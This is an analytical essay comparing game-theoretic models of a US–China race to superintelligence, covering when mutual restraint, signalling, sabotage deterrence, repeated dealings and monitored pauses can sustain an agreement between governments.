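In the RAND model, the careful countries still develop AGI. Roussel and colleagues' "pause" is similar. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning the race safely. The pause they model is therefore two states both proceeding with great care, though they present the result as support for a moratorium. A ban that left nobody with superintelligence would have different payoffs, and a government that expected great benefits from safe superintelligence would find it less attractive than the modeled pause.

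### When one country is ahead

American and Chinese developers may not be equal rivals. Roussel and colleagues let one state lead, which produces an outcome they call "Subversion". Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both paused, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. If the harm from catastrophe is set at 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. Even after allowing for catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.18 from racing and 0.10 from pausing.

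Two equal states could have kept to a joint pause at the same cost of catastrophe, but with this gap they could do so only if the cost were above about 3.7. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when states are evenly matched, but their formulas imply that a joint pause is easiest to sustain at parity. A larger gap reduces the leader's temptation but increases the laggard's, and an agreement needs both states. American export controls on chips could therefore make a joint pause harder to reach if they left China with little chance of winning a careful race.

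Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result with a different model. Two firms can change speed at any moment, and each sees the other's progress immediately. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays within what current knowledge makes safe. Beyond that point, a disaster may occur at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

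In the model's restrained equilibrium, called *pacing*, equally advanced firms develop AI only as fast as safety advances. If one firm is ahead, it may slow down or stop while the other develops at full speed and catches up. For the United States, this would mean letting China catch up before agreeing to restraint. That would be rational in the model but hard for an American president to defend.

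Restraint in this model also has to begin early enough. If AI has already advanced far beyond what is safe, stopping leaves the existing danger in place until safety research catches up, and the firms lose profits while they wait. Past a certain point, both firms do better if they keep racing, even though they would have held back had they started from a safer position.

### A race with no finishing line

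Nobody wins the race outright in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Profits keep changing until disaster strikes, if it ever does. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Safety advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed of development. The *effective hazard* sums up how dangerous racing is from the point where AI is still just safe. The results then depend on two thresholds:

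- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep up permanent pacing;
- from there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety gains 1 − g more units of capability per unit of time. If its rival also races, each extra unit adds only α − β to the firm's profit growth, so a fairly small danger is enough to deter a joint race. If the rival will race regardless, each unit the firm gives up lowers its profit growth by α, so the danger must be greater to make restraint worthwhile.

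In one illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. A constant hazard of 0.5 would mean about a 39 per cent chance of disaster in one unit of time, and a hazard of 1 about 63 per cent. These risks are very large, but so are the rewards, since one more unit of a firm's own capability multiplies its profits about sevenfold.

The illustration uses an effective hazard of 0.9, at which both outcomes are possible. A firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the result is permanent safety. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down for a while yields 0.3396 and racing at once yields 0.3448. This difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

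Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier, because a firm gives up less by keeping pace with it. If the hazard is constant and g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Patient firms also have more reason to pace themselves, because the worst dangers of a race come later.

Knowing a rival's progress helps Fudenberg and Koh's firms cooperate, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors found that it could increase the danger in their 2016 model. The timing of decisions probably explains much of the difference. Competitors in the 2016 model choose only once, so they can use what they know to decide how much safety to give up, but they cannot respond to each other later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond as soon as they see the other speed up, so neither gets ahead by surprise.

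Pacing becomes harder when the model allows firms to hide new capabilities for a fixed time. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing is stable only if that time is short enough, but when the danger is high enough, pacing is stable no matter how long firms can hide them.

The model fits firms better than governments. A disaster in the model only ends profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they counted the harm to everyone else. Governments presumably would count some of it. But a government that expects superintelligence to settle the balance of power believes the race has a finishing line, which the model doesn't include. The model also requires both sides to know where danger begins, which nobody can currently measure.

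### States that value a lead for its own sake

In the models discussed so far, a lead matters for the security or profit it brings. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) adds a "rivalry coefficient" to states' utility function, which is the weight they give to capability relative to a rival's. If relative capability matters more to both states than absolute safety, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper is mainly about an economy in which AI can do far more work than people have time to check. Its utility function for states has no term for catastrophe, so the model leaves out any tradeoff between rivalry and the fear that everyone might lose everything.

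In the five-case example's assurance game, racing alone carries a 55 per cent risk and is worth 0.9, while joint restraint is worth 1. Suppose each government dislikes seeing its rival do well, and so subtracts one fifth of the rival's payoff from its own. Joint restraint falls to 0.8 because the rival also does well, but racing alone falls only to about 0.86 because the rival ends up dominated or destroyed. A joint race is then worth 0.29 and holding back alone is worth nothing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

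With that much rivalry, joint restraint would be stable only if the risk of racing alone exceeded 58 per cent, instead of 50. The threshold would rise to 72 per cent if governments subtracted half of the rival's payoff from their own, and to 94 per cent if they subtracted nine tenths. Two governments that cared only about the difference between their payoffs would value joint restraint no more than a catastrophe that destroyed both, because either outcome leaves them level.

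### Where the models part

| Model | What winning brings | Danger from a lone racer | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Survival, which joint restraint also offers | War, loss of control, tyranny at home | Assurance game |
| Abraham and colleagues | The difference between first and second place | The same as from two racers | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game |
| Roussel and colleagues | A winner's advantage, from nothing to everything | 15 per cent if the racer wins | Depends on the cost of catastrophe, the gap and the uncertainty |
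| Fudenberg and Koh | No final victory, only higher profits while ahead | The same as from two racers, if the lone racer starts level | Racing, pacing or either |
| Catalini and colleagues | A higher relative position | No catastrophe in the model | Prisoner's dilemma if rivalry is strong |

How much a country gains by winning the race depends partly on the military advantage it would get. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If either view is right, the winner's advantage is smaller than advocates of racing suppose, and less fear is needed for restraint. But a smaller advantage would also undermine Katzke and Futerman's argument for restraint, which relies on a decisive advantage to explain why a rival would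 risk war to stop the project.

Most of the modellers say little about how much danger a second racer adds. In the RAND model, the danger is the same whether one side races or both do. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with equal states and low uncertainty, the risk is about 12 per cent if one races and 15 per cent if both do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the most advanced AI in existence. So none of these models turns into Chicken when the rivals are equal, although a real race might if competition made both sides much more careless.

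Rivalry undermines restraint in Catalini and colleagues' model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, stronger rivalry (a higher β) makes permanent pacing easier to sustain. In their illustration with a constant hazard, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the danger needed for pacing from 0.5 to 0.25. Each firm's progress then cancels more of the other's, so racing together is hardly worth the danger, and neither firm can gain a lead because the other responds at once. Rivalry is therefore most damaging when a country thinks it can get ahead and stay ahead.

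It is hard to tell from public statements how much governments value a lead for its own sake. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump insisting that the United States is leading China "and all others", and will continue to. He may want the lead because he thinks it keeps the country safe, in which case evidence that racing is dangerous should make him want it less. If he wants the lead for its own sake, that evidence would have to be much stronger to change his mind.

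## How much confidence in the rival is still needed

Even if fear has made both governments prefer joint restraint, each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. The four payoffs determine how confident it must be.

### The confidence threshold

Let q be the probability, in one government's judgement, that its rival will hold back. If the government holds back too, it can expect qC + (1 − q)S. If it races, it can expect qT + (1 − q)R. Holding back is at least as good when

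q × (C − T) ≥ (1 − q) × (R − S), which means q ≥ (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

R − S is what a government loses by trusting a rival that races. C − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that would have held back. With V at 2 and d at 0.4, as in the five-case model, the results are:

| p1 | p2 | C − T | R − S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.164 | 89% |
| 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 64% |
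| 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.008 | Under 1% |

A government that has only just come to prefer joint restraint needs to be nearly certain that its rival will also hold back. As its fear grows, it can hold back even when its rival is much less likely to do the same. Even in the last row, where a second racer adds no danger, two terrified governments would race only if each were almost sure that the other would. In an assurance game, fear therefore reduces the trust required, often greatly, but never to zero.

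Published payoffs give a similar range. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma to allow for the dangers of a race and for doubts about the winner's dominance. A government then gets 3 from either racing alone or joint restraint, 1 from a joint race and 0 from holding back alone. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But by the rule above, a government would have to be completely certain of its rival's restraint to hold back, since holding back gains it nothing if the rival does the same and loses it 1 if the rival races. The confidence required drops to one third only when they add the benefits of cooperation, which raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5.

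In the RAND model with the values used earlier, the confidence threshold is 2/c, where c is the added danger. That is 67 per cent when c is 3 and 20 per cent when c is 10. With the payoffs that fit Katzke and Futerman's text, the threshold is one ninth, or about 11 per cent. They rely on a low threshold to claim that imperfect verification would be enough.

Fear of the rival, by contrast, raises the confidence needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the slogan "Better dead than Red". Taken literally, the slogan means that d is below 0, the value assigned to catastrophe. If d is −1, the confidence needed rises from 64 to 86 per cent in the table's second row and from 23 to 50 per cent in the fourth. A government with these values would race against a racing rival even if it were certain that a joint race would end in disaster.

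### When only one government is afraid

If only one government has assurance-game payoffs and knows it is the only one, its q is 0 and both countries race. Usually, though, neither government would know how frightened the other was. An unafraid rival would certainly race, so q can't be higher than the probability that the rival is afraid. Two governments that both fear the race at the 0.55 and 0.7 level will therefore both race if each sees only a 60 per cent chance that the other shares that fear.

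Common knowledge matters because it isn't enough for one government to learn that the other is afraid. Suppose Washington learns that Beijing is afraid, but Beijing still thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that Washington is. Beijing will race, and if Washington realises this, it will race too, even though it knows Beijing is afraid. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) likewise concludes that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict.

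### What a declaration of fear is worth

The two governments may achieve nothing by telling each other that they are afraid. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained why in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a game in which two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both players would like to agree to cooperate. But a player who has privately decided to play safe also wants the other to cooperate, since that brings 8 instead of 7. Such a player will make the same promise as an honest one, so the promise carries no information. Economists call messages that are non-binding and don't affect the payoffs *cheap talk*.

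The same argument applies to the AI race. In the five-case model, a country that races always does better if its rival holds back (T is greater than R), because a second racer never makes the first one safer or more likely to win. So a government that planned to race would have good reason to tell its rival "we are afraid too".

People are more trusting than the theory suggests. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had pairs of students in Barcelona play games like Aumann's for money. One player first sent the other a note stating an intended choice. Senders promised to cooperate 95 per cent of the time, and both players cooperated in 86 per cent of rounds. Without notes, both cooperated in only 13 to 21 per cent.

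The order of events mattered, as the economist Joseph Farrell had suggested. When senders had to make their own choice before writing the note, the results were not dramatically different from those without notes. A government with a large programme under way and data centres half built is more like these senders than like a player who writes the note first and chooses afterwards.

Earlier experiments gave Aumann more support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players send messages. When both promised to cooperate, players kept their promises only half the time. They kept them 96 per cent of the time in a similar game, where a player who chose the safe option received the same payoff whatever the other did.

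Unlike these players, governments also don't know which game their rival is in. In the prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran for comparison, senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept only 12 per cent of those promises. If a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and governments make promises at the same rates as these students, hearing a promise should raise its estimate that the rival is in an assurance game only from 50 to 55 per cent. A joint declaration by Trump and Xi might help two frightened governments coordinate, but it would do little to show either of them that the other was frightened.

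Katzke and Futerman see some value in public commitments, because a state that breaks one damages its credibility. But they accept that no realistic commitment could outweigh the stakes for a state that believes its survival is in question. They also suggest that two rational states, each knowing the other was rational, would understand that neither had a reason to cheat. That does not follow from their own model, in which two rational states would still race if each expected the other to.

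### Signals that only a trustworthy state would send

If statements are too easy to make to be convincing, a government can try to prove its intentions by making a sacrifice. The political scientist Kydd (2000) worked out when this succeeds in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, and later in the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, meaning it has assurance-game payoffs, and untrustworthy if it would rather exploit it. Reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

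The emphasis on risk is important because expense alone does not show that a government fears losing control. Compare a government that puts the two risks at 0.55 and 0.7 with one that has no such fear. If the frightened government persuades its rival to hold back, it moves from a joint race (0.36) to joint restraint (1) and gains 0.64. If the unafraid government does the same, it moves from a joint race (1.2) to racing alone (2) and gains 0.8. The unafraid government would therefore pay more for a lavish summit or a donation to a safety fund if that would convince its rival.

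A useful signal must hurt a country that intends to race more than one that doesn't. For example, a gesture might halve what a country could later gain by racing alone. An unafraid government could then get at most 1 that way, less than the 1.2 it expects from a joint race, so it wouldn't make the gesture. A frightened government doesn't want to race alone, so it loses nothing if its rival responds by holding back. If the rival ignores the gesture, the frightened government might get 0.18 instead of 0.36. That risk is worth taking if the chance of a response is at least 22 per cent, far below the 64 per cent needed when neither side can see the other's choice before making its own.

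A government that dreaded domination would need more confidence to make the same gesture. With d at −1, it would want at least a 41 per cent chance of a response. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe a debate over whether well-meaning states can always find a signal that is "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending". Offensive realists think states have to assume the worst about each other, in which case such signals would have little effect.

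Rendall and colleagues propose sharing AI safety research. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and argue that similar openness about AI would signal cooperative intentions. But they also note that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. Even a government that meant to race would therefore have a motive to share safety research, so sharing it is weaker evidence of cooperative intentions than it appears.

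If the shared research worked, it would also make racing alone less frightening. A fall in p1 from 0.55 to 0.45 would raise T to 1.1 and bring back the temptation to break an agreement. Sharing may well be worthwhile anyway because it makes disaster less likely, but building trust would not be its main benefit.

Rules that bind a country's own developers would be a more convincing signal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a state bent on racing has reason to avoid any rule that might slow its own progress, so to accept one it would have to give up what it most wants. Racing sends the opposite signal and can convince the rival that it must race too, bringing about the contest that each side feared.

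A country determined to win the AI race would also seem unlikely to sell advanced chips to its rival. Rendall and colleagues treat Washington's decision to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions as evidence that the United States has not consistently raced. But the decision may not reassure Beijing, which could attribute it to Nvidia's wish for sales.

### Restraint by threat

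Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect reassurance to work. They consider a moratorium without verification unrealistic, because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. No state would make a bid for AI dominance, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

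*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating sabotage measures, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default. The threat alone might lead countries to police themselves, though this would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

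In the model, the threat of sabotage lowers T, the value of racing alone. A government that puts the two risks at only 0.1 and 0.2 values racing alone at 1.8. If sabotage would leave it with 0.6, racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint once the chance of sabotage exceeds two thirds. Deterrence can therefore restrain a government that has little fear of losing control, which neither talk nor reassurance can do.

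But a government must be willing to carry out the sabotage. Suppose success would restore parity, worth 1, and failure would start a war as bad as any AI catastrophe, worth 0. The alternative is to race back. For the calm government in the previous example, racing back is worth 0.96, so it would choose sabotage only if it were more than 96 per cent sure of success. A government that puts the risks at 0.55 and 0.7 values racing back at only 0.36, so a 37 per cent chance of success would be enough. Greater fear of AI therefore makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but also makes a government more willing to risk war.

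*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the case in three steps. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, so it acts to sabotage the project, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The last step is a game of Chicken. Washington might equally expect Beijing to back down, since Beijing would also be risking a world war.

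Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless, though they think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites precedents, but they offer limited reassurance because the sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme took place in wartime, and the American cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea targeted countries far weaker than the United States. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford rejects the parallel with nuclear deterrence.

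Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it, because better algorithms and chips would continue to spread even if large data centres were under threat. They add that developers might use AI to make their systems very hard to hack. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and a government might launch one because it wrongly believed that a data centre was training a dangerous model.

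Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's most important objection is that MAIM restrains a state only if that state expects its rival to attack. That expectation depends on whether it thinks the rival sees advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or a route to dominance. Deterrence doesn't require either side to trust the other's intentions, but each must still know what the other fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state should try MAIM, because an ordinary race might carry just as great a risk of escalation.

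According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an AI Frontiers essay defending MAIM, much of this danger comes from superintelligence itself and would exist even without a doctrine of deterrence. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt them. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The essay replies that a bid for dominance could itself count as an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence.

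Two of those critics have since helped develop alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, so that conflict is less attractive and American progress is harder to disrupt.

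If resilience also helped a country withstand a rival that reached superintelligence first, misplaced trust would do less harm. Raising d from 0.4 to 0.8, with the risks held at 0.55 and 0.7, lowers the confidence needed for restraint from 64 to 38 per cent without any increase in fear. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which can deter a state only while that state's AI projects remain easy to sabotage.

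## Whether repeated dealings can hold an agreement together when cheating is hidden

Two governments that expect to deal with each other for years can also deter cheating without sabotage, by threatening to abandon an agreement if the other breaks it. This threat can lead both to hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing in any single round. But each government has to discover the other's cheating while there is still time to respond.

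### The value of the next round

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this idea famous in the early 1980s by running computer tournaments of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move. In 1985, Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that rivals cooperate more easily if there are few of them and they expect to keep dealing with each other.

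A harsher strategy, the *grim trigger*, is easier to analyse. Each country holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value a government puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

A government that keeps the agreement gets C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets T once and R ever after, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

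C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, which means δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

Suppose each country earns the payoffs of the five-case model in every round, with V at 2 and d at 0.4. If p1 is 0.1 and p2 is 0.2, a country that cheats gains 0.8 once and loses 0.04 in each later round, so δ must be at least 0.95 for the agreement to hold. If p1 is 0.3 and p2 is 0.5, it gains 0.4 once and loses 0.4 in each later round, so a δ of 0.5 is enough. Both cases are prisoner's dilemmas, but the more frightened governments can keep an agreement even if they are much less patient.

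In a single round, only the fear of racing alone (p1) reduces the temptation to cheat. In repeated rounds, the fear of a joint race (p2) also deters cheating, because a joint race is the punishment. With p1 held at 0.1, raising p2 from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the δ required to sustain the agreement from 0.95 to 0.61. A government that trusts its own engineers and fears only a joint race could therefore have reason to keep an agreement.

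These figures count a catastrophe as the loss of one round's payoff. If losing control ended the game, a race would also put every later round at risk, and the required δ would fall from 0.95 to about 0.67 in the first case and from 0.5 to about 0.37 in the second.

Some evidence suggests that people reciprocate in a race like this. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players met for at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. But they also turned to it when they fell behind, and those who began unsafely tended to continue.

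Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often players took the risk. But the risk fell only on the player who chose it, so the experiment didn't test the fear of a shared disaster. The paper also reports a simulation of a population in which successful strategies spread. When selection was strong, the most successful strategy at a maximum risk of 10 per cent was always to develop unsafely. At 60 per cent it was to start unsafely and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent it was to start safely and then copy.

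### Cheating that takes time to discover

Copying an opponent is simple when every move is visible. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, included the ability to recognise a breach among the conditions for reciprocity between states. Suppose that a cheater gets k rounds of racing alone before its rival responds. It then receives T for k rounds and R afterwards, and restraint is at least as good when

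δ^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

If δ is 0.9 and the bound is 0.5, the agreement survives a lag of up to six rounds (0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, but to the seventh is 0.48). Greater fear lets an agreement survive a longer lag. Very patient governments, with a δ of 0.99, could tolerate a lag of only four rounds if they put the two risks at 0.1 and 0.2, but 68 rounds if they put them at 0.3 and 0.5.

This formula may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a cheater loses its advantage as soon as its rival responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a firm that races secretly for a time L builds a lead of (1 − g)L and keeps it after the other firm starts racing too. With the values from their earlier illustration and a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing lasts only if firms can hide their progress for at most about 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61 units.

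When the hazard is 1 or higher, the length of the lag doesn't matter, because racing alone is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the other firm never responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that when the hazard is lower, firms could shorten the lag by having their internal research monitored by an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

A government also needs to know whether its rival has really stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, both stop when the danger gets high enough, because the first to stop knows the second will see it and follow. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

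Faster detection doesn't always help. When each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, a modest improvement in detection can let each wait for proof that the other has stopped without losing much. Each then wants to stop second, and the equilibrium in which both stop at once disappears. It returns when detection becomes even faster.

### False alarms

An honest country can also be mistaken for a cheat. Economists first analysed this problem in cartels, whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. In Green and Porter's model (*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, 1984), each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price might mean that someone has cheated or only that demand is weak.

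The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to limiting output. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and everyone knows that a low price reflects weak demand. They still have to carry out the punishment, because otherwise each firm would gain by secretly producing more and blaming the low price on weak demand. In one example, with numbers close to the estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, although no member has broken the agreement.

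The same reasoning shows how reliable the alarms in an AI agreement would have to be. Let f be the probability of a false alarm in a round when both countries hold back, and h the probability that a real breakout sets off the alarm. If the only punishment is a joint race, no amount of patience can sustain restraint unless h/f is greater than (T − R)/(C − R). That ratio is 21 for governments that put the two risks at 0.1 and 0.2, but only 2 for those that put them at 0.3 and 0.5. If a breakout had a 50 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, the less worried governments could tolerate false alarms in about 2 per cent of rounds, and the more worried ones in almost 25 per cent.

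But a false alarm would do more harm between frightened governments, because it would start a race that they think has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Cartel members can also return to their old output after a price war, whereas two countries that raced for ten weeks would still have the more capable AI they had built. Both governments would therefore have good reason to overlook an ambiguous alarm, and a cheater could count on that.

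### When one breakout decides the race

Repetition deters cheating only if the victim can punish the cheater in a later round. If a breakout lets one country dominate the other within months, the victim may never get that chance. This is like an infinitely long lag: δ^k falls to zero, and even perfectly patient governments cheat whenever T exceeds C.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that builds powerful AI, gains a decisive advantage and then chooses whether to use that advantage against its rival. The rival can act only beforehand, so the leading state must show in advance that it will not abuse its position, or else risk a preventive attack.

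An agreement can still work if its members discover a breakout before it succeeds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race. If an agreement relies only on verification, the victim of cheating could go back to racing as quickly as the cheater, which reduces what the cheater gains. Such an agreement may still look fragile, because either side could leave it quickly.

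Suppose the rival detects a breakout in time with probability z. The cheater then gets R, and otherwise it gets T. Restraint is at least as good when

C ≥ (1 − z)T + zR, which means z ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The lower bound that applied to the discount factor now applies to the chance of timely detection. An agreement needs that chance to be at least 95 per cent in the first case above and 50 per cent in the second.

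### A pause on a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause around this condition, but also assumes that monitoring costs money and that the time available to respond to a breakout shrinks as the pause goes on. The model is partly a test of Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause AI development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

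In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. During a pause of up to 36 months, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The *response window* is the time a country has to detect and answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. Gan takes the leader's response window to be the time a cheating follower would need to catch up. At first this is 12 months, twice the follower's lag, because the follower slows as it catches up. About four fifths of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it nears a leader that has stopped.

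Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

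This is a prisoner's dilemma, and by the formula above, the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent, to deter a breakout. This low chance is enough because a country gains only 0.7 if its breakout succeeds but loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time. At that minimum, though, a country that broke out anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of avoiding timely detection. A government that wanted protection against an irrational or desperate rival would need much better monitoring.

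At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of detecting a breakout within 12 months requires monitoring that would discover a continuing breakout after 31 months on average. Each country will accept a monitoring cost of up to 1.5, because the pause is worth 1.5 more to it than a joint race. At Gan's baseline cost, the most a country can get within that limit is a 49 per cent chance of catching a breakout within 12 months.

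The window then shrinks, although the gap between the two countries' AI looks the same throughout. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a follower that cheats later starts with more of it and catches up sooner.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (expected findings per month) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
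|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A joint race is worth 1, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. That preference begins at month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is possible until month 31.8, after which the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation can never start.

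The agreement also ends sooner if the leader is slow to respond. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Faster growth in computing power has a similar effect. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9 even if the leader can restart at once. An agreement that also froze the computing power available for research would remove this time limit, but each side would then have to check the other's chips as well as its research.

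Gan stresses that these dates are illustrations. No evidence supports the numbers chosen for the value of survival, the value of control or the cost of monitoring. The lag and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model also leaves out the problem that Green and Porter studied, because it treats every alarm as genuine and visible to both countries.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheats from the first day falls behind, but after restarting it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that achievement matters, the follower's breakout is not decisive and the leader has less to fear.

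### Rivals of nearly equal strength

A follower could catch up sooner if the two countries were more evenly matched. If it were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would accept at the baseline cost. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin.

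If the two countries have equally capable AI, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so the result depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If the progress made in the first six months of a full-speed race is enough, then at the baseline cost no agreement can start. If a cheater needs 12 months' worth of progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it needs 18 months' worth, until month 22.8.

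In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a joint pause was easiest to sustain between equals, because a weaker state has little to lose by gambling. Gan's model shows the same effect. If the leader would get 55 per cent of strategic control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. A large American lead would therefore give Beijing more reason to attempt a breakout, even though Washington would have more time to respond.

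### Adding safety research to the bargain

An agreement could last longer if it also required both countries to do the same amount of safety research and included checks that they did. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of 32 per cent, over a 36-month pause and the race that follows. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout is then less tempting and both countries will give up more to prevent one, so cooperation can last until month 25.5.

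This result holds only if the research makes the pause safer without also making it safer to race alone. Gan assumes that a follower that breaks out goes back to its own, weaker safety programme. In practice it would presumably keep what it had learned. If that also cut the risk of racing alone by 32 per cent, T would rise from 3.2 to 3.52, and the window needed for cooperation would grow from 6.89 to about 7.7 months. The agreement would then end earlier than without the extra research.

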